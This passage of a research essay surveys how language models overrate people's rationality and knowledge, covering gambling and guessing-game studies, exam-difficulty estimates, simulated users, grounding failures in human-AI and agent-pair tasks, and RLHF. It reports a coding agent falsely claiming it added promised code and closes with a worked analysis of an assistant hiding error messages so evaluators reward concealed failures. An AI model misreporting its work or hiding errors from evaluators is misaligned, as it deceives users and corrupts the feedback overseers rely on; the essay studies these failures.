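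The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Both also correlated closely with the ranking from a formula that treats the chooser as noisily rational, like the Boltzmann model in robotics (0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people). In a harder version with choices between sets of electric shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.87.

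People interpret one another's choices as if the chooser were rational, although they often gamble irrationally themselves. A model that makes the same assumption mispredicts human behaviour, even though its predictions match what people expect of one another. This error is hard to spot by reading transcripts, because a simulated person who acts too rationally may look natural to a human reviewer.

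But the experiment does not show whether models overrate people more than people overrate each other, because Liu and colleagues had no data on how people would predict others' choices in the same gambles. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people err in the same direction as GPT-4o, expecting others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others are.

### Later models

No one seems to have directly repeated the gamble predictions on models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up and shares two authors with the gamble study. It uses 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses, such as one on a 10 × 10 board where seven in a row wins. More than 450 people estimated, without playing the games, how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was, assuming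 both sides played "reasonably". The models answered the same questions.

For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that another set accounts for. People judged the games as beginners, and their judgements had an R² of 0.62 with perfect play. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the figure was 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. The models' agreement with people's judgements rose up to o3 and then fell with GPT-5, even though GPT-5's judgements were closer to perfect play.

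Collins and colleagues then changed "reasonably" to "optimally" in the prompt. o3's answers moved close to perfect play, so its earlier answers had included some allowance for ordinary players. GPT-5's answers hardly moved closer, because it had already treated reasonable play as nearly perfect. The test did not include a prompt asking for a beginner's judgement, which might have helped. The human figures are opinions about how games would go, so if beginners misjudge their own games, a model could disagree with them and still be right about the results.

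There is more evidence on how newer models gamble for themselves. This is different from predicting people, but the two gave similar results in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o's correlation with the expected-value rule was 0.93 when the prompt told it to make the choice itself. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure alternative, and 3% when it was worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless a prompt tells them otherwise. If these models predict people by the same calculation they use for themselves, there is still a gap between their predictions and what people choose.

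Other results fit less well. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models from 2024 and earlier. On questions about preferences, such as whether to take $500 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the more advanced models answered more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. The preference questions are well known, so the models may have learned the typical human answers from published work.

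*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found an error in the opposite direction from the one Liu and colleagues reported. It gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked the models to predict the participants' choices in a series of lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the participants showed, and the predictions were further off in Chinese than in English. So models don't always assume that people maximize expected value. Their predictions seem to depend a good deal on the prompt and the type of gamble.

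### A guessing game

In December 2025, the press reported that ChatGPT and Claude overestimate human rationality. These reports were based on *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which studied a different task. Five models played a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins.

If the fraction is two thirds and five players pick 50, 40, 33, 22 and 5, the average is 30 and the target is 20. The player who picked 22 wins, although the player who picked 5 may have reasoned furthest. If everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50, so 33 is a good guess. If everyone sees that, 22 is better, then 15, and so on down to 0. When players can choose any number, everyone choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, the only result in which nobody could do better by changing their own guess. But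 0 wins only if the others have followed the same reasoning.

The researchers copied 16 set-ups from earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers per model for each set-up. In the prompt, they described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as those opponents. In one set-up with 18 players and a target of two thirds, students had guessed 36.7 on average. The models' averages ranged from 22.2 for GPT-4o mini to 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick.

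HSE University said in a press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, that models often play "too smart" and lose. The paper doesn't report how often they would have won. A model can guess below the students' average and still win, because the winning number is below that average too. As a fairer check, the table uses the averages that Alekseenko and colleagues report for two set-ups to show what the other 17 players would have to average for each model's guess to be exactly right.

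| Model | Guess when the target is half | Opponents' average that would make it right | Guess when the target is two thirds | Opponents' average that would make it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 42 | 22.0 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 40 | 22.2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 26 | 16.2 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 19 | 14.9 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Students' real average | | 27 | | 37 |

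Gemini and Llama played as if the students reasoned further than they did, Llama by a wide margin. Claude was almost exactly right when the target was half and too low when it was two thirds. The two GPT models were nearly right at two thirds, but at half they guessed as if the students were less sophisticated than they were.

The GPT models underrated experts as well. People at game theory conferences had guessed 19 on average in a game with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average, which makes the winning number just under 13. GPT-4o guessed 20.5 and GPT-4o mini guessed 21.6. Claude's guess of 15.3 was closer but also too high.

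Because the models were instructed to share their opponents' abilities, each may have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. If so, the right comparison is with the students' average, and all five models reasoned further than that. The study is better evidence that models are poor stand-ins for students than that they misjudge students as opponents.

In the two-player set-ups, a low guess doesn't show what a model assumes about its opponent. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so a guess of 0 can't lose, whatever the other player does. None of the models' answers included this reasoning. Against first-year students, who had guessed 36, the models' guesses averaged between 19 and 26, which was better play.

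The models did respond to descriptions of their opponents. In one pair of set-ups, the opponents were described as people with high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. With a target of half, Claude guessed 5.4 against high scorers and 21.0 against low scorers, and the other four models also guessed lower against high scorers. A model can therefore change its estimate of a partner when the prompt supplies the relevant fact, but the prompt may not include it.

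Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, got a contrary result with the same type of game. The models played one another and reasoned less deeply than people had in earlier experiments. At most they took the first step of reasoning, which is to respond to players who don't think about anyone else. Depth of reasoning in this game varies with the model and the set-up. Alekseenko and colleagues found that it also varied with model size. Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) often guessed higher than people, and the 405-billion version guessed much lower.

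### Judging what students find hard

People who know something tend to overestimate how easily others will understand it, which is called the *curse of knowledge*. An expert may skip a step that a beginner needs because the expert no longer notices taking it. Language models now have more knowledge than most students in most subjects, so they could make a similar mistake. Exam questions test whether a model overrates people's knowledge and skill.

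Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. Each question had a difficulty rating from trials with real students. The models received each question with its correct answer, which may make a question look easier than it is.

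The correlation between the models' ranking of the questions by difficulty and the real ranking averaged 0.28. It was weakest for the medical questions (0.13) and strongest for SAT mathematics (0.41). GPT-4.1 did best overall with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale while the real difficulties were spread widely, which is evidence of overrating. The correlations alone don't show this, because a model could rank every question correctly and still rate them all too easy.

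*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result from Brazil, where ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam.

An obvious explanation is that the models judge difficulty by how hard they find a question themselves. Li and colleagues tested this by treating the models as a class of students and working out which questions they got wrong. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

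P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The difficulty calculated from the models' mistakes matched how hard the questions were for students even less well than the models' stated estimates did. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. The stated estimates must therefore draw on something besides the models' performance, perhaps what people have written about which topics are hard.

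This differs from the usual account of the curse of knowledge, in which experts assume that what is easy for them is easy for others. Human experts also have sources of correction that a model may lack. They were once beginners, and teachers see their students' mistakes. Li and colleagues compared the models with students' results, not with teachers' estimates, so their study can't establish whether teachers would have been more accurate.

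Greater ability doesn't have to make someone worse at judging others. Alekseenko and colleagues mention experiments with the guessing game in which people who scored higher on cognitive tests adjusted better to their opponents' ability, while people below a certain level did not adjust at all. In another experiment, 72% of participants felt they could predict a game theorist better than a granny. People may find it easier to predict an opponent who follows a theory, and the same could be true of models.

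### Training and testing with simulated users

Estimates like these matter more when developers use one language model to play the user while they train or test another. Developers do this because real users are slow and expensive, while a model can hold thousands of conversations in an afternoon. An assistant trained this way learns what works with the simulated user.

Suppose an assistant is trained with simulated users to explain how to set up a router, either in a single message or one step at a time. In this invented example, 95% of simulated users succeed with the single message and 98% with separate steps. The developers subtract five points for the longer conversation, so the single message scores 95, the separate steps score 93, and training favours the single message. If 60% of real users succeed with the single message and 90% with separate steps, the scores should have been 60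 and 85. Testing with the same simulated users would not reveal the problem, because 95% of them would still succeed. Simulated users who cooperate too readily could cause the same problem, since few of them would skip a step or give up halfway.

This argument depends on simulated users being too capable, and research on simulated exam-takers supports that premise. Li and colleagues found that models kept answering questions correctly when prompted to act as weak students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* links the problem to training, which rewards assistants for perfect answers, and reports that the bias can get worse as models improve. But these studies measured the simulated exam-takers without using them to train an assistant, so they did not test the effect on assistants.

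If every simulated student is too able, it is also hard to tell from their answers which questions are harder. Suppose two questions differ in difficulty by one unit in the Rasch formula. A student whose ability equals the harder question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right and a 73% chance on the easier one, a difference that shows up after relatively few answers. For a simulated student five units more able, the chances are 99.3% and 99.8%. A developer comparing two explanations would have the same problem, because nearly every simulated user would understand both.

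Training on people's ratings may also introduce this error. Liu and colleagues suggest that when people rate a chatbot's answers, they reward what they expect of others, and people expect others to be rational. They propose training separate models to match human expectations and human behaviour. By contrast, Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings partly explains why larger models answer preference questions more like people do, but neither group tested its idea.

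Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly by changing the prompt. Li and colleagues asked each model to rate the questions' difficulty while playing a weak, an average and a strong student, then averaged these ratings with its ordinary rating. This raised the average correlation with real difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The individual roles had erratic effects, so the gain came from averaging rather than from imitating a weak student convincingly.

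*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game. In the usual version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value ($2 × ½, $4 × ¼ and so on), so the total is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. Telling the models to reason as human decision makers removed some of the most extreme answers. But when the researchers changed the game's structure, most of the models' response patterns still differed from people's. A plausible answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a simulated person will respond like a real one to another question.

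*Sparks of Rationality* illustrates why role-playing may have this limit. In its example, a model that is supposed to show fear still works out first that expected value favours the gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear.

Changing the question can help a little. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each machine, its average squared error fell from 0.164 to 0.128, but its correlation with real choices didn't improve. A more direct method is to train the model on real behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite Binz and Schulz, who trained a language model further on the choices13k data and found that it predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for the purpose. This method requires records of how the people concerned behave, and developers may have very few for a small group, such as blind users of a new app.

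## How people and AI systems build common ground, and where it fails

People also misjudge what their partners know. In experiments by Krauss and Fussell in the early 1990s, reviewed by Poelitz and colleagues, speakers overestimated how much of their knowledge their listeners shared. They tended to start with a minimal description and use the listener's reaction to judge whether it was enough. A wrong estimate does little harm if the conversation soon corrects it. Establishing common ground by asking, confirming, acknowledging and correcting is called *grounding*. An AI system with a poor model of its human partner could recover in the same way if it does its share of the grounding.

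### Presenting and accepting

*Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, gives the standard account of grounding. One person presents something, such as a description or an instruction, and it becomes common ground once the other has accepted it. Speakers look for positive evidence of acceptance, such as an acknowledgement, a relevant reply or continued attention. They move on when they have enough evidence for their current purpose, a threshold called the *grounding criterion*. For example, a nod is enough for a remark about the weather, but someone taking down a phone number usually reads it back.

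Clark and Brennan also proposed that people try to minimise their combined effort. Composing a perfect description can take more effort than offering a rough one and adjusting it. The effort also falls with practice. In telephone experiments in the 1960s, Krauss and colleagues had people describe unfamiliar designs to each other, and the descriptions grew shorter as each pair settled on names for the designs.

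The medium affects how much effort each step takes. A listener on the telephone can say "uh-huh" without interrupting. Text chat doesn't allow this, but both sides can reread old messages and edit new ones before sending them. Seeing the same work can take even less effort, because a partner's actions show whether they have understood. In a bicycle repair experiment, pairs working side by side finished about 25% faster than remote pairs, while adding video to an audio link made no significant difference. Both partners must be able to make sense of the view. When ChatGPT directed a woman with low vision to glass doors, the camera image helped only ChatGPT.

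Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended the idea from conversation to joint activity, in which what each participant does depends on the others. In a 2004 article on making automation a "team player", they argued that a machine must not only be good at its own part of the job but also let its partners predict and direct it. It must also keep to an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and help maintain and repair common ground.

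### A check that could not reveal the error

A short exchange between two AI systems shows how a misunderstanding can persist despite apparent agreement. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of xAI's Grok-3 the same maze, drawn in text symbols. Each copy's map hid about half the cells, so the two had to share what they could see and agree on every move.

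The first copy gave positions on its map as (row, column) but did not state the order. The second copy put the column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which refer to the same cells in either order, so the two copies could agree on both without revealing that they were using different orders.

The first copy then reported that (1,2) was open, meaning row 1, column 2. In the second copy's system, (1,2) meant column 1, row 2, where its map showed a wall. The first copy had also wrongly reported (2,1) as open, although that cell was hidden on its map, which made the mix-up harder to resolve.

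The unconfirmed assumption was made with the first pair of coordinates, before any disagreement was visible. Stating the order of the coordinates would have prevented the problem. So would checking a cell whose two numbers differ, because a check is useful only if the possible interpretations give different answers. For the same reason, asking a person "is that clear?" often tells an assistant little, since someone who has misunderstood may also say yes.

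### Solving a puzzle with GPT-4.1

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models of the time asked for clarification less often than people did and seldom took the initiative in establishing common ground. Some products have since built in questions. Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, for example, asks follow-up questions before it starts work on a query. Two studies from 2026 found that people and models can converge on the same names for objects. But a model can repeat a user's word without keeping track of what the word refers to, so Poelitz and colleagues designed a benchmark in which a pair succeeds only if the partners' actions fit together.

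One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern made of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern without seeing it. They communicate by text. They solve a practice puzzle and then four more, which use the same four pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that agrees on names early can reuse them.

The researchers recruited 40 people in the UK and paired each with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Half of the participants were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. The other pairs communicated only in words. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern matched the target exactly and how many words the pair used. They also used GPT-5.2 to label each message as presenting, clarifying, repairing or accepting something.

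Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles (p < .001). Neither group improved significantly over the four puzzles, although the repeated pieces gave them a chance to. In earlier experiments with two people, pairs who lost the shared view talked more to make up for it. Here, pairs without the view used about as many words as pairs with it, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. Most of their messages just accepted what their partner had said.

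The transcripts suggest one reason. In a pair without a shared view, GPT-4.1 told a participant where to place a piece, and the participant asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the participant's progress and went on to the next instruction. Neither could check the placement alone, because the participant could not see the target while the model could not see the board. They could have checked it together if the model had asked the participant to describe the board. Moving on instead was a small but clear case of overrating, because the model acted as if the participant could verify the placement unaided.

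Some repairs also didn't last. One participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. In another pairing, the model referred to the pieces by identification numbers from its own code, and participants adopted them, typing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Participants did most of the adapting to reach this shared vocabulary, and they then had to remember the numbers or ask for a list.

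The study covers one model, one set of prompts and 40 people, with no comparison group of human pairs. People may also have contributed to the lack of repair. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. If participants expected little from asking questions, they had a reason to stop, and unhelpful answers would have strengthened that expectation.

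### Who does the repairing

*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, by Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), presents a conceptual framework centred on the burden of repairing misunderstandings. The framework is based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work with language models at large technology companies. It distinguishes three ways of working. In one-shot assistance, the user makes a request and fixes the result afterwards. In weak collaboration, the work goes through many rounds of revision, but the user still has to work out what went wrong and restore the missing assumptions. In grounded collaboration, the system helps reveal and correct misunderstandings.

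Vishwarupe and colleagues propose judging a collaboration by who carries the burden of repair. By this test, the exchange about the glass doors was weak collaboration, since the woman had to notice the problem and ask for another landmark. But a low burden of repair may mean either that the partners understand each other or that neither has noticed a misunderstanding. In the puzzle experiment, pairs without a shared view made fewer repairs but more errors.

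The practitioners described several ways to make grounding easier. They narrowed tasks and fixed formats so that fewer assumptions had to be shared. They asked the system to restate its assumptions or summarise the state of the work, and they provided ways to undo or contest a result. The interviews did not measure whether any of this improved results.

### What pairs of AI systems can show

Much of the recent evidence on grounding comes from AI systems working with each other, because researchers can run thousands of such conversations and score them automatically. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on their mazes. Each model solved a maze alone with the full map, then alone with both half-maps, and finally with a copy of itself, where each had one half-map. Nearly all the models did reliably worse with a copy than alone. The difficulty of combining the half-maps doesn't fully explain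 this drop, because the models also had to combine them in the second test.

When OpenAI's o3 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 sent the opening message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means that the agreed route reached the goal. o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but did not set up a way to describe locations. After a poor opening, o3 partly imitated its partner's style and did less to establish common ground.

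In another test, o3 wrote only the first message before a weaker model took over, and the results still improved substantially. o3 had seen only half of the maze at that point, so it could not have passed on the solution. It helped less when it joined after two weaker models had already exchanged several messages. People usually send the first message in a conversation with an AI, so an assistant that copies the style of a vague request could miss the best chance to clarify it.

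*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic task. Two coding agents, AI systems that edit and run software, each had to add a different feature to their own copy of the same project. The researchers then merged the two agents' changes and tested the result. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

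Letting the agents exchange messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failed case, the agents established common ground about which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

The researchers also read 50 failed attempts in detail. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent had explained its work and the other received the message but carried on as if that work was not happening. Another 32% involved promises that were broken or could not be checked, and the remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

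Newer models do better at drawing out information, so the gaps found in 2024 don't apply to every current model. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models in small teams with other AI models and a scripted teammate. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. In one group of tasks, a teammate held the deciding fact without realising it mattered, so the model had to keep asking. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 88% of these tests. Seven models with openly available weights averaged 30%.

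Two copies of the same model have about as much in common as any two partners could, so their failure to agree on something as simple as the order of coordinates is good evidence that they are poor at building common ground. But these tests can't show how well a model would work with a person. A person may spot a contradiction that another model would miss, or give up sooner. People also read more slowly and remember less of a long exchange. An opening message like o3's might help another model but overwhelm someone reading it on a phone.

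### Asking a language model for medical advice

The most detailed evidence about people comes from an Oxford-led randomised experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors had drafted ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

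The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose how to respond and named the conditions they thought relevant.

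The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. The table shows how often an answer or conversation contained at least one relevant condition.

| Source of the answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

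The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using language models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response. The models alone chose the right response in 48.8% to 64.7% of cases, and the people using them did so in less than 44.2%. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

In the table, the share falls on average by about 26 percentage points when a participant describes the scenario to the model, compared with when the model is given the scenario directly. It falls by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more was lost in passing the answer back than in describing the problem.

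To study the first loss, the researchers read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to the model's questions, but in the other nine they did not. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model might suggest. One seemed to withhold information to test the model's answer.

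The models made errors of their own. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case. In another, it recommended a partial US telephone number and then the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK. It had no basis for assuming either country and could have asked. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

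The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions, which helped only if they could tell which condition fit. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring, which favours longer lists because an answer counted as correct if it contained one relevant condition.

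The failures in Bean and colleagues' experiment are consistent with the models overrating their users, but the experiment does not prove this because the researchers did not measure what the models assumed about users. The conversations often relied on participants to know which symptoms mattered and to choose between diagnoses, and many could do neither. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know what to mention.

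The comparison also somewhat favors the models alone, because the scenarios contained everything the doctors considered necessary, while a real patient has to put symptoms into words. But participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone who is really ill might try harder and could check a symptom by noticing how they feel. The researchers ran the experiment in late 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would do better.

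The experiment also tests whether simulated users make AI systems look better than they are. The researchers repeated it with GPT-4o playing the patients. These patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem. When choosing a response, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while people varied much more. Their success at naming conditions also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

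### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking takes time, and a system that confirmed everything would be tiresome to use. Poelitz and colleagues mention work by Dillenbourg and others suggesting that grounding depends on how likely information is to be unshared, how much effort it takes to share it, and how serious the consequences are if nobody does. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

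Suppose a user needs ten seconds to answer a question and two minutes to undo a wrong assumption. Asking saves time on average if the assumption is wrong more than about 8% of the time. If the assumption is wrong 30% of the time but the system estimates 2%, it won't ask, although asking would save the user an average of 26 seconds. A system that overrates its user is therefore less likely to ask the question that would reveal the error.

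The measured benefits of grounding come mostly from tests without people. The clearest evidence is the maze experiment, in which the researchers changed who established the common ground by having o3 write only the opening message, and the results improved. Poelitz and colleagues also cite some evidence from people, a 2025 study by a different Wu and colleagues in which models trained to do more grounding collaborated better. The researchers trained the models with simulated users but also tested them with 201 real people, who were more satisfied and spent less time on the task.

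In *CooperBench*, stating a plan was more closely linked to success than asking questions. Agents made conflicting edits in 29.4% of attempts when one of them sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% when neither did. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had conflicts. Khatua and colleagues interpret questions as a sign of trouble, since struggling agents tend to ask more of them. These correlations do not show that asking fewer questions would help. Communication took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps.

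Stating a plan interrupts less than asking a question, because a partner who agrees doesn't have to reply. But the partner needs to be able to recognise a mistake in the plan. An assistant could tell a blind user, "I'll direct you by sounds and by things you can touch", and the user would know at once whether that suited them. If it told a patient which diagnosis it was assuming, the patient's silence would be much weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right. A question about a symptom would be better there, since patients know what they feel even when they don't know what it means.

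None of these studies measured how much a question disrupts a person who is busy with something else, so they don't show how often an assistant should ask. That probably depends on the task, since a wrong guess about whether someone can see a staircase is harder to correct than one about the tone of an email.

### Promises without guilt

Johnson and colleagues thought an AI might lack shared emotions. These emotions matter to cooperation partly because they make promises believable. People who would feel guilty about letting a partner down have a reason to keep their word even if nobody would find out. Shame and the fear of a bad reputation give them further reason when others would find out. A partner who knows this can rely on a promise without checking it. When an AI system makes a promise, its partner has no comparable reason to expect that breaking it would be bad for the system.

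In one *CooperBench* failure, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines in the code and later reported that it had done so. Its partner could not see the agent's copy of the project and relied on that claim, but the promised code was missing from the merged version. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should back up such claims with evidence, for example by pasting in the relevant code. Partners could then check a claim instead of trusting it, but this doesn't help those who can't verify the evidence, who most need a promise they can rely on.

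Emotions also carry information. In another group of tests by Wu and colleagues, a scripted teammate who knew an important fact became upset and withdrew. The model had to notice, respond to the concern and bring the teammate back into the work. The five leading models passed only 45% of these tests. In one task, a team had to combine clues to work out who had caused a car crash. In a study of people, 93% of groups chose the right driver, as did all five leading models when their teammates behaved normally. When a teammate went quiet, the 18 models chose correctly in only 20% of runs. The human groups did not face the same withdrawal, so this doesn't show that people would have handled it better.

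A lack of shared emotion may also change how people treat an AI. In nine experiments published in 2021, Karpus and colleagues had people play economic games with a partner described as either a human or an AI. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a human would, but they cooperated less with it and exploited it more. Low expectations of the AI therefore don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people feel less guilt about taking advantage of a machine.

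Current models may be easy to exploit in this way. Wu and colleagues had models divide resources with a scripted teammate who pressed for a worse division, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. The leading models accepted the teammate's offer in 81% of runs, compared with 6% when the teammate was cooperative. On average, the resulting deals were still worth 95% of the best possible total. People had also found such negotiations difficult. Only one of the 13 human pairs whose negotiations the researchers adapted for the public tasks had reached the best joint deal.

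Losing trust can also harm a team's work. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 126 people planned and wrote astronomy posts with a human or an AI partner. It reports that when the AI left out information, trust in the team fell, which hurt communication and performance. The evidence is weak because the paper describes the experiment's design inconsistently. It states that each participant experienced both kinds of misunderstanding, but also that each was assigned to only one of four conditions.

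Like guilt, the expectation of working together again can discourage partners from cheating. Suppose two partners each earn 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. One who cheats while the other cooperates earns 5 points in that round, but the other never cooperates again. The cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. If the probability of another round is always *p*, the expected number of later rounds is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so cheating earns more on average only if *p* is below one half.

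Responding to how a partner behaved last time requires memory, though not feelings. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh can't withhold cooperation from a user who exploited it before. The user can remember the assistant, but an update may change how it behaves, so one version's reputation may be a poor guide to the next.

Institutions can fill some of these gaps. People routinely rely on companies, which feel no guilt either, because courts, contracts and regulators make broken promises expensive. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that cooperation depends on arrangements among people, organisations and AI systems that keep adapting to one another. Developers therefore cannot add it to a single system as a skill, and should treat institutions as part of the design. This is a position paper,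 and it acknowledges that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and social norms take months or years to follow.

Institutions also tend to act after harm occurs. A court can award damages to someone who fell down a staircase because an assistant failed to give a promised warning, and the prospect of paying them gives the developer a reason to test the feature. But while the person is walking, their safety depends on whether the assistant warns them and whether they have another way to notice the stairs.

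## When the person cannot see or check what the AI relies on

Asking a person a question or seeking their approval is useful only if they can see what they are being asked about and tell a right answer from a wrong one. Developers rely on people's judgements to train AI systems and to supervise them afterwards. An algorithm or procedure overrates a person when it treats their judgement as better informed than it was.

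### Feedback on work that people only partly see

Many developers train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two pieces of the system's work and pick the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm infers a score for any piece of work, and the system then learns to produce work that scores highly. The algorithm interprets the choices with the same Boltzmann-rational model that robots use to interpret demonstrations. If G(s) is the real value of a piece of work s to the person, then:

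P(person prefers s to s′) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (G(s) − G(s′))))

The formula assumes that the person knows everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what follows when they don't, for example because an assistant runs commands in the background and the user sees only a log. In their version, the person judges each piece of work by the value they expect it to have after seeing the record o:

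V(o) = sum over every possible s of B(s | o) × G(s)

B(s | o) is the probability the person assigns to s having happened, given the record o. The person compares V(o) with V(o′), but the algorithm treats the choice as a comparison of G(s) with G(s′). Here the designer overrates the person by choosing an algorithm that assumes the person saw everything.

One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. An empty log may then mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. In an illustration with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user and a skipped one is worth 0. A failure loses the user 4 points if the error is visible and 6 if it is hidden, because a hidden error takes longer to find. Attempts succeed half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whether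 or not the assistant suppresses errors.

An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the job. The log's expected value is therefore 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 0, or −1.5. With β = 1, the evaluator has a 92% chance of preferring the empty log to one that shows an error. If they had known about the hidden failure, that chance would have been 12%. From the 92% preference rate, the algorithm estimates that hiding an error is 2.5 points better than showing it, when it is 2 points worse.

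| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 2.25 |
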